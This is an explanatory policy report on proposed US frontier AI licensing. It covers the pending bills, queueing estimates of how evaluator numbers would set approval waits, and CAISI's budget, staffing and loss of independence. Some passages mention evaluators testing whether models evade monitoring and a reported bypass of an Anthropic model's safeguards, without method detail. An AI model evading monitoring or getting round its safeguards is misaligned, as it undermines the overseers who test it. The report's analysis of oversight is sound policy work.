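# Regulator Staffing and the Pace of Frontier AI Approvals

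## What a licence for frontier AI would involve and where the law stands

Under proposed frontier AI licensing, a developer would need a government agency's approval before training or releasing a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Governments already license aircraft designs, nuclear reactors and medicines this way. Specialists at the agency review the applicant's safety evidence and sometimes run their own tests, while the applicant waits for their decision.

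Under the same rule for AI, the pace of new models would depend partly on how many evaluators the agency employs (specialists who test a model for dangerous capabilities or check a developer's safety evidence), how long their queue is, and how much money Congress gives the agency. The United States had no such system in December 2026, so any estimate of how much staffing would matter has to rely on related evidence, such as the mathematics of queues, the record of voluntary government testing and the history of agencies that license other things.

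### What makes a rule a licence

The clearest mark of a licence is that the developer has to wait if the agency does nothing, whereas under almost every milder rule the developer may go ahead.

Registration requires a developer to tell the authorities what it is building. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission once a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations, but it can continue its work in the meantime. Disclosure requires a developer to publish information. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

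In an audit, an outsider checks a developer's conduct against a standard or the developer's own promises, usually on a fixed schedule rather than for each model. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new duties by Tam, a lawyer. An auditor's finding does not by itself stop a developer from doing anything. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the digital-rights group the Center for Democracy & Technology, as arguing that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

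The US government now relies mostly on voluntary pre-deployment testing. Developers share unreleased models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which took a slightly longer name in autumn 2026. No statute requires developers to take part or to wait for the results before releasing a model.

Some bills would let the government stop a model without requiring developers to get approval first. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A department with this power but too few evaluators would miss problems without slowing developers, whereas a shortage at a licensing agency would delay every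 developer waiting for approval.

### The points at which a licence could apply

A developer could need permission at four moments in a model's life, and an evaluator would do rather different work at each.

There is no model to test at the start of a training run, so the evaluator would check how much computing power the developer plans to use, what abilities it predicts from smaller models, how it will protect the finished weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), and which results would lead it to halt the run. A licence at this stage also needs a trigger that people can calculate in advance. In the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the trigger is more than 10^26 training operations, counting the original run and any later substantial modification, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). This number is easy to check but is only a rough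 guide to how dangerous a model is. The number of operations is commonly approximated as six times the model's parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, just over the threshold.

The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff work with the model, often to build its successor. An evaluator would test whether the model acts outside its instructions or evades monitoring, and would inspect the limits on what it can access inside the company. A licence that covered only public release would not require these checks. The incident behind the Kill Switch Act, a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, began during an OpenAI test of a model the company had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast's account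 of the text, Lieu's bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it.

Most people picture a licence that a developer needs before releasing a model. An evaluator tests whether the near-final model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, then tries to get round its safeguards as a user might. Under the American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) would do this work. It would receive the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

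The same bill would require a fresh review after a substantial modification. Developers update models often, so the agency's workload would depend heavily on how the law defines "substantial". Suppose a company trains one model, uses it internally, releases it and then makes three large updates. The company would file one application if only the first release needed a licence, but six if training, internal use and each update needed one too.

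The stage at which a developer needs a licence also determines what a backlog of undecided applications would delay. If only release required a licence, a long backlog would keep new models from customers, but the developer could still use them for research. Lost sales might eventually reduce the research budget, but that would slow research much less than a queue for permission to train.

One proposal would license the company as well as the model. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework and not yet a bill, would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would need separate approval before release.

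### From Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency in testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The agency would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued for acting before release because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and its capabilities are hard to keep from spreading. The paper treated licensing as one option for enforcing safety standards, alongside a supervisor with enforcement powers. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework centred on an independent licensing body. Licensees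 would have had to maintain risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting.

Legislators then proposed weaker measures. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but it did not require a licence. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced system, but not to pass its tests.

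Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, moved towards mandatory review in June 2026. His company had until then backed transparency laws because, it argued, nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with serious implications for cybersecurity, had settled that doubt. He proposed a scheme modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. His list of elements does not specify whether a developer could release a model before officials had decided, so the scheme could be either a licence or a compulsory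 test with a veto.

Anthropic lobbied for less demanding rules than those in the essay. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and argued that it might make it legally harder than before to block a dangerous release.

On 30 November Amodei (2026) proposed something tougher in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his five principles, as reported in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would assess risks before training, internal use and release, and authorities could halt any of the three. Companies would also wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the agency could extend the wait. This last rule is meant to cause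 delay, which is only a side effect of ordinary licensing. Critics in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* thought even these measures were too weak and wanted an outright ban on superintelligent systems.

### The law in December 2026

None of these proposals had become federal law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give agencies up to 30 days' early access to their most advanced models. The order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit, MeriTalk reported. In September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that is also voluntary, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

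In practice the administration has held models back anyway. About two weeks after the June order, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for federal agencies, national laboratories and around 100 vetted US companies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Also in June, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the White House had vetted. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who was about to join OpenAI, as complaining that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration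 itself".

The European Union has stronger formal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but developers do not need its permission to train one.

The table compares five rival bills before Congress. It draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and on coverage in MeriTalk and Broadband Breakfast. The information on the FRONTIER Act's emergency power comes from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

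| Bill | Sponsors and date (2026) | Who examines the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff, 3 December | Independent organisations | Withhold the approval that every release would need |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, outline 19 November | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use | Block a release that looks unacceptably dangerous; issue emergency halts |
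| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer and Lawler, 10 November | The NSA | Make deployment depend, in general, on its recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan, July; Trahan has since revised it | Independent assessors | Suspend work that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran, 23 July | Nobody beforehand | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |

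Only the MONITOR Act would plainly create a licence, and Hashim and colleagues remark that it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act goes further in one respect, by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capability, though most of the Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. By contrast, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, left the decision to release a dangerous model with the developer.

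It is hard to predict whether any of them will pass. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

### Why an agency may be slow, and how it can be wrong

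If a licensing law passed and approvals took a year, an observer could infer very little about the cause from the delay alone. A strict agency takes long because it asks for more evidence, and it would do so even with a single application. In an understaffed agency, files sit unopened, and waits grow when applications rise and shrink when new evaluators start work. Under political direction, similar models get different treatment, and decisions arrive when a minister or president wants them. To distinguish these causes, a researcher would need to know when evaluators opened and closed each file and what they requested, and to compare this information across applicants.

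More hiring might not fix another cause of delay, at least not quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, points out that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Without an agreed test, evaluators will be slow however many there are.

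When Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June 2026, White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of the company's frontier models. This was an extremely strict demand, and security experts thought it might be impossible to meet. The terms then shifted over two weeks of negotiation, which looks more like politics than strictness. Nothing in Lau and colleagues' account suggests that the models were held up by a shortage of evaluators, so a larger testing staff would probably not have brought them back much sooner, though a quick and trusted test of the reported bypass might have shortened the argument.

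Such an agency should be judged on the accuracy of its decisions as well as their speed. It can err by approving a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. Suppose that after testing, the evaluators put the probability that a model is dangerous at *p*. Let *L* be the harm from approving a dangerous model and *D* the loss from holding back a safe one. The expected harm from approval is then *pL* and the expected loss from refusal is (1 − *p*)*D*, so the agency should refuse whenever *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *L*). If a wrong approval would do 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the agency should refuse any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

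Much of the disagreement over licensing is about the sizes of *L* and *D*. Amodei, for example, worries more about missed dangers with AI models, but more about delay with the medicines that AI may help to invent, since a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline.

A stricter approval threshold stops more dangerous models but also more safe ones. To reduce both errors, an agency needs better information about each model, which requires sound tests and evaluators' time. When evaluators have no time left, the outcome for models still in the queue depends on the default on silence, the rule for what an applicant may do if the agency hasn't responded. If applicants must wait, the shortage of evaluators holds back safe models along with dangerous ones. If they may proceed, as the American AI Security Act would allow once the NSA exceeded its time limit, dangerous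 models can be released unexamined.

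## How the number of reviewers sets waiting times

How long a developer waits for a licence depends mostly on the agency's spare capacity, meaning the gap between the number of reviews it can finish in a year and the number of applications it receives. An agency that can finish 24 reviews and receives 20 applications will keep up in the long run, but its applicants may still wait for months because applications sometimes arrive together and some reviews take unusually long. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, provides a way to calculate the length of the wait.

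### A worked example

Let λ be the number of applications a year, μ the number of reviews one team of evaluators can finish in a year, and *c* the number of teams. Utilisation, λ/(*c*μ), is the share of time the teams spend working. If it stays below 1, the backlog rises and falls but does not grow for ever.

Under Little's law, *L* = λ*W*, where *L* is the average number of applications at the agency, whether waiting or under review, λ is the average rate at which they arrive, and *W* is the average time each one spends there. The law holds for almost any queue that is stable over the long run, regardless of the order in which the agency reviews applications. If an agency receives 20 applications a year and has an average of six waiting or under review, each one spends an average of 6/20 of a year there, or about 110 days.

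To find out how much another team would help, the committee would need a formula for the waiting time itself. The usual choice is the Erlang C formula, which gives the average wait before a review starts:

wait = *C* / (*c*μ − λ)

The denominator is the spare capacity, and *C* is the probability that a new application finds every team busy. To calculate *C*, let *a* = λ/μ, which is the workload measured in teams, and let *B* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) / (1 − *a*/*c*). Then

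*C* = *B* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! + *B*)

Suppose each team finishes eight reviews a year, so a review takes about 46 days, and developers file 20 applications a year. These figures are illustrative, and real reviews may be much shorter or longer. The workload *a* is 20/8, or 2.5 teams. With three teams, *a*³/3! is 2.604 and 1 − *a*/*c* is 0.167, so *B* is 15.625. The remaining terms, 1 + 2.5 + 3.125, add up to 6.625, so *C* is 15.625/(15.625 + 6.625), or 0.70. Dividing this by the spare capacity of four reviews a year gives an average wait of 0.176 years, or 64 days. The review then takes another 46 days on average.

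| Teams | Applications a year | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 50% | 13% | 2 days |
| 4 | 20 | 63% | 32% | 10 days |
| 3 | 20 | 83% | 70% | 64 days |
| 3 | 22 | 92% | 85% | 155 days |
| 3 | 23 | 96% | 92% | 337 days |
| 2 | 20 | Overloaded | Nearly certain | Keeps growing |

Two teams can finish only 16 reviews a year, so the backlog grows by four applications every year and the wait keeps getting longer.

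### Why waits climb so steeply near full capacity

Cutting the number of teams from four to three reduces staff by a quarter but makes the average wait more than six times as long. If applications then rise by 10%, from 20 to 22, the wait more than doubles.

Only spare capacity can clear a backlog. Suppose six extra applications pile up because several developers filed in the same month and one review ran long. Four teams at full capacity finish 32 reviews a year. If 20 new applications arrive each year, they can reduce the backlog by 12 a year and clear it in six months. Three teams can reduce it by only four a year, which takes 18 months. If developers file 22 applications a year instead of 20, three teams need three years, and another bad month will probably come before then. Quiet months don't make up for this, because evaluators can't review applications that developers haven't filed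 yet.

A well-run agency would therefore look somewhat idle. With four teams, the evaluators have no application to work on 38% of the time, which a budget committee could easily mistake for waste. The damage from cutting a team would also take a while to appear. The waits in the table are long-run averages, and an agency that started with an empty queue and received 22 applications a year would need several years to reach a 155-day wait.

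Real queues would depart from the Erlang formula. It applies when applications arrive at random and independently of each other, but AI companies tend to release models in clumps, which makes waits longer. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The formula also applies when review lengths vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly 46 days, the average wait would be roughly half as long.

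The assumption of one shared queue matters even more. If each of the three teams handled only its own third of the applications, some teams would sit idle while others had a line, and the average wait would rise from 64 days to 228. Something like this could happen if each team worked only with particular companies. With a shared queue, a larger agency has shorter waits even when its teams are equally busy. Six teams facing 40 applications are as busy as three teams facing 20, but their applicants wait only 27 days on average.

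There is some direct evidence that staffing affects waits. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 new drug applications submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1977 and 2000, and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. This number may not apply elsewhere, or even to the FDA in other years, because according to queueing theory, a hundred extra people would shorten waits much more at an agency close to full capacity than at one with plenty of slack.

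### Fixed delays and throughput caps

A 155-day wait delays decisions but doesn't reduce the number of models that get one each year. The three-team agency receives 22 applications a year and, in the long run, finishes 22 reviews a year.

If a developer completes a model every three months and starts on the next one immediately, a 60-day hold before release makes every model 60 days late. The delay doesn't grow, even over ten years. Customers wait longer for the first model, then get a new one every three months, as they would have without the hold.

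The two-team agency can complete at most 16 reviews a year, and the delay grows as surplus applications accumulate. An application filed after one year has four surplus applications ahead of it, which add three months to its wait. After two years, the extra wait is six months. If developers kept filing all their releases and the agency reviewed them in order, four years' worth of releases would take five years to come out.

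A fixed delay can also slow progress if later work has to wait for the review. Suppose a model takes six months to build and two months to review. If the developer can build the next model during the review, it produces two models a year. If it must wait for the decision before starting, each cycle takes eight months and it produces an average of one and a half a year. A licence to train is therefore much more likely to slow progress than a licence to release, though a developer that already knew what it wanted to build next could recover some of the time by filing its training plan early.

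Waiting for permission for internal use delays the next model to the extent that the developer relies on the finished model to do research for it. This is why Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before internal use would slow a company down. Waiting for a release licence could have a milder effect if the developer learns from customer complaints what to fix in the next model.

Developers would probably also change what they file, and could save up small updates for fewer, larger applications. If they merged the three-team agency's 22 applications in pairs, 11 would remain. If a merged application took no longer to review, the average wait would fall from 155 days to about five. If it took twice as long, the teams would be as busy as before and the wait would double to 309 days. Bundling therefore helps only if evaluators can review one merged application faster than two separate ones.

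Drug companies seem to respond to slow reviews. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, reports an analysis of drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005, which found that companies were less likely to develop drugs for the kinds of disease where reviews took longer on average. This is only suggestive, because the diseases with slow reviews may also be the hardest to develop drugs for.

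### How many models would need review

The example of 20 applications a year is fairly realistic, at least for a licence that covered only the release of leading models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) set a new record on the index, and seven of them came out in 2025.

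An agency would have to review more than the models that set records, since a model slightly behind the leader may be just as dangerous. Epoch's table lists 24 models released in the year to 13 August 2026 that scored within five points of the record at the time of their release. If versions that the same company released on the same day count as one application, the total is 20 applications. OpenAI and Anthropic built 19 of the 24 models.

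The estimate is sensitive to the cutoff. A band of six points instead of five would add five more models. The total also leaves out models that companies used internally and never released, as well as updates too small for Epoch to score separately. If developers needed separate permission to train and to release, 20 models would mean 40 applications. Even the difference between 20 and 24 applications matters for the three-team agency. It can finish exactly 24 reviews, so its queue would never settle if it received 24 applications.

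A law would use a different trigger anyway, such as the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels both figures speculative. If the estimates are right, the threshold would have covered Grok 4, which didn't set a record on the index, but not GPT-5, which did.

These counts also suggest that a throughput cap might slow the frontier less than it first appears. Only about seven models set records each year, so the two-team agency could review all of them within its 16 slots if it took them first. Even a single team could just about manage. The cheaper versions and the runners-up would be left in the queue. But nobody knows for certain before testing which models will set records, and every developer would insist that its own deserved priority.

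### What a 60-day hold would cost

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a 60-day hold on every release would leave the best available model about 2.3 points (14 × 60/365) lower than it would otherwise be. This is roughly the gap between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out a month apart. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the rate at about 15 points a year from April 2024 and about 8 before then. At those rates, the same hold would lower the best available score by about 2.5 or 1.3 points.

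The same conversion works for the queues in the table if the 46-day review is added to each wait. The public frontier would be about 2.1 points behind with four teams, 4.2 points behind with three teams, and 7.7 points behind with three teams and 22 applications.

All of these are constant lags behind an unchanged trend, and they apply only to what the public can use, since the developers would still have the newer models in-house. Some of the lag might overlap with safety testing that the companies do before release anyway. A lag of 2.3 points would also be hard to see, because Epoch's 90% prediction range for a record-setting model released on 10 December 2026 runs from about 165 to 175.

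For an individual company, though, 60 days is a long time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the lead on the index changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. An equal hold for every developer wouldn't change the order of releases, but waits in a queue are uneven, and a company stuck behind an unusually long review could lose its entire lead before it was allowed to sell its model.

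### When to stop gathering evidence

In *Protection without Capture*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004) treated the length of a review as the agency's choice rather than as a given. In his model of drug approval, an agency watches evidence about a drug accumulate and decides when it knows enough. Waiting for more information has value because approving a harmful drug would damage the agency's reputation in a way that a later recall couldn't repair. Waiting also hurts the agency politically, because patients and companies want the drug.

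Suppose a drug's true danger is *d*, the rate at which it harms people. By time *t* the agency has observed harm equal to *dt* plus random noise with variance σ²*t*. If its uncertainty about *d* before the review (the variance of its initial estimate) is *s*, its remaining uncertainty is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/σ²)

Each month of review reduces uncertainty by less than the one before. If *s* and σ² are both 1 and *t* is in months, uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first month but takes another two months to reach 0.25.

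The agency approves the drug once its estimate of the danger falls to a barrier. With perfect information the barrier would be δ*A*, where *A* is the political payoff from approval and δ is the rate at which the agency discounts the future. While the agency is still uncertain, it sets a lower, stricter barrier, equal to δ*A* minus the value of waiting for more evidence. As uncertainty shrinks, the value of waiting falls and the barrier rises towards δ*A*. As a result, very quick approvals are rare even for safe drugs, and strong public demand shortens reviews. Some drugs never win approval, although the agency never formally rejects them.

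That last result fits poorly with the queue model, in which every review eventually ends. If a doubtful AI model kept one of three teams busy indefinitely, the other two would fall four applications further behind each year. An agency would need a way to reject such an application or set it aside.

Carpenter's model doesn't include staff numbers, but we can use it to work out what a shortage would do. If an agency puts half as many evaluators on each file, evidence comes in half as fast, and reaching any given level of certainty takes twice as long. But each extra week of waiting also yields less information for the same political damage, so the agency should be willing to decide with less certainty. The review could end up longer or shorter, but the decision would rest on weaker evidence either way. A long queue would lead the agency to accept even less certainty, because each additional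 day on one file also delays the files behind it.

The model also predicts that frequent applicants get faster approvals, because the agency starts out less uncertain about them. This holds even if the agency isn't trying to favour them and, up to a point, even if their safety record is below average. In AI, this effect would favour OpenAI and Anthropic over a newcomer. Staff turnover might widen the gap. Carpenter conjectures that when experienced reviewers leave and the agency loses their knowledge of companies, famous companies suffer less because their public reputation partly replaces that knowledge.

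Two later papers bring the theory closer to AI testing. Drug trials mostly produce a steady flow of data, but an AI evaluator may find nothing wrong for weeks and then discover a way to make a model help with a weapon. Carpenter and Grimmer (2007), in *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, added rare pieces of bad news to the steady flow and showed that such news can make errors more common. They also found that deadlines can speed up decisions but cause more errors. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA decisions pile up just before deadlines.

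In the other paper, *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting model companies that run experiments and then choose whether to submit a product. When the experiments are short, the agency is more likely to approve bad products from large companies and to reject good ones from small companies. The pattern reverses when the experiments are long. So an agency could treat large and small developers differently even if it has no bias.

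### Whether reviews stay the same length

An agency under pressure is strongly tempted to shorten its reviews. If the three teams with 22 applications and a 155-day wait cut their average review from 46 days to 38, each team could finish 9.6 reviews a year instead of eight, and the average wait would fall to 32 days. The agency would save each applicant more than four months by giving up about a week of testing per model.

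The lost testing could matter a lot when the danger is hard to find. Suppose evaluators testing a dangerous model would find the problem at random, once every 30 days on average. The chance that they miss it in *t* days is then e^(−*t*/30). They would miss it 22% of the time in a 46-day review, 28% in a 38-day review, and 46% in a 23-day review.

We can't predict from theory whether a real agency would let the line grow or hurry its reviews. The queue model takes the length of a review as given. In the stopping model, the length depends on how much the agency fears a disaster compared with complaints about delay, which nobody can measure in advance for an agency that doesn't exist. An agency that hurried because it feared complaints more would seem well staffed to anyone who looked only at its backlog.

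## Staff and budgets of the government bodies that test AI models

CAISI is the closest thing the United States has to a licensing agency's testing staff, and it is very small. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI for fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026, according to the budget newsletter Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years.

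CAISI also had money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. In July 2024 the fund awarded $10 million to CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, to build evaluation tools and test models. GSA's official notice, *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), calls the award an investment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls it a loan and says it was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The appropriation plus half the loan comes to about $15 million for fiscal 2026. Unless something replaced the loan, CAISI's funding fell back to about $10 million a year from October.

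The administration asked Congress for considerably more in fiscal 2027. The House Science Committee's July hearing paper, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), puts the request at $27 million, while a NIST budget presentation (2026) puts it at $28 million. The smaller figure seems to leave out a routine adjustment of about $0.9 million. The request would also pay for 34 new posts in AI. The administration paired it with cuts to NIST's quantum and biotechnology programmes.

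Money to expand CAISI may be hard to find. According to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House spending bill would give $725 million to the NIST account that funds CAISI. Excluding money for local projects, that is $119 million less than the account had in fiscal 2026. NIST would have to cut other research to expand CAISI.

### How many people the money could pay for

IFP's May 2026 costing can be used to estimate how many staff these budgets would fund. It assumes a salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 with benefits and other employment costs. It adds 10% for overheads, then adds 10% of the subtotal for contracts and 8% for computing. Each employee therefore costs about $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or $454,000 a year. The administration's request implies a similar figure, since $16 million for 34 posts is about $472,000 each.

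| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Staff it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half the modernisation loan | 33 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, a House bill | 44 |
| $27 million | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | 185 |
| $100 million | Rep. Jay Obernolte's estimate | 220 |

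These are estimates of what the money could buy, not headcounts. CAISI can borrow people from other agencies, and it may spend more or less on computing than IFP assumes.

Many of these people would have other work to do. In March 2026 NIST (2026) described four kinds of testing at CAISI: general ability in areas such as mathematics and software engineering, national security risks, Chinese models, and the security of AI agents against attack. The centre also helps to write standards. In IFP's $84 million version, $24.6 million goes to developing evaluations and standards, and only $13.7 million goes to running evaluations and monitoring the field. If the same share of a $15 million budget went to running evaluations and monitoring, it would pay for about seven people.

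A centre as small as CAISI would presumably assign a larger share of its staff to running tests. Even so, if each of the three teams in the earlier queueing example had ten evaluators, they would fill 30 of the 33 posts that $15 million could fund.

### Why the House bill stopped at $20 million

Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363 in June 2026 to write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), posted before the committee met, authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Even the full $20 million would be less than the $26 million that IFP estimates for a limited version of the centre, with basic evaluations and little work with industry.

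At the committee's meeting on 25 June, Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The chairman, Brian Babin, said he also supported a larger figure but didn't want to endanger the bill's progress. The committee then approved the bill unanimously.

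The obstacle seems to have been procedural. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that a House rule prevents newly introduced bills from allocating more to an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which for CAISI was $20 million. It says the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which differs slightly from Roll Call's account of an amendment offered and withdrawn. In both accounts, the committee never voted on the larger sum. The $20 million therefore reflects the limit under House procedure and is weak evidence of how much money the members thought CAISI needed.

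At a July hearing, Obernolte said that CAISI would actually need "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that CAISI could use more resources but didn't name a figure. An earlier, broader draft by Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have given the centre $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

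The $100 million is a round figure from a politician, and Obernolte acknowledged in June that nobody could yet know the right amount. IFP's $84 million is better supported, because the think tank listed CAISI's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan and asked evaluation organisations what each would require. But the plan doesn't include licensing. An agency that could refuse a licence would also need lawyers to defend its refusals and staff to track applications and inspect companies, so $84 million could be too low.

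H.R. 9363 wouldn't turn CAISI into that agency. The posted text gives CAISI's director no regulatory power. It also bars federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gives CAISI under the bill to regulate that company's related activities. A later licensing law would have to remove this restriction, or evaluators might be unable to use CAISI's existing evidence about a model when deciding on its licence.

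### Who runs CAISI

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as its head. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Fall was running the centre by June. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, Burns's replacement resigned after a few months and the centre had no permanent leader afterwards. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was also serving as the centre's acting director. The centre had lost other staff too, though Associated Press doesn't say how many.

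Even so, people in Washington widely considered its technical staff among the best in the city, Transformer reported in July. The staff included Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions. But in a group this small, one or two resignations could remove most of the expertise in a particular danger, such as biological weapons, while barely changing the headcount.

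In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the President's new executive order. The centre continued testing internally but had not resumed publishing by November, although members of Congress had begun asking about the reports in August. The halt was hard to reconcile with the administration's budget request, which had included $5 million for work such as researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models.

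In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The technology news site The Information broke the news, and CNA carried a Reuters summary. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the administration's AI decision-making. In November, the Associated Press cited two former government officials who described a looser arrangement, in which officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

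Critics saw this as a loss of independence and worried that political officials might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies. The removal of Burns and the halt to public reports made that worry more credible. Some results, such as how to make a model attack a computer network, may need to stay secret for security reasons. But if all the reports are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials have withheld a result to protect the public or to protect a company.

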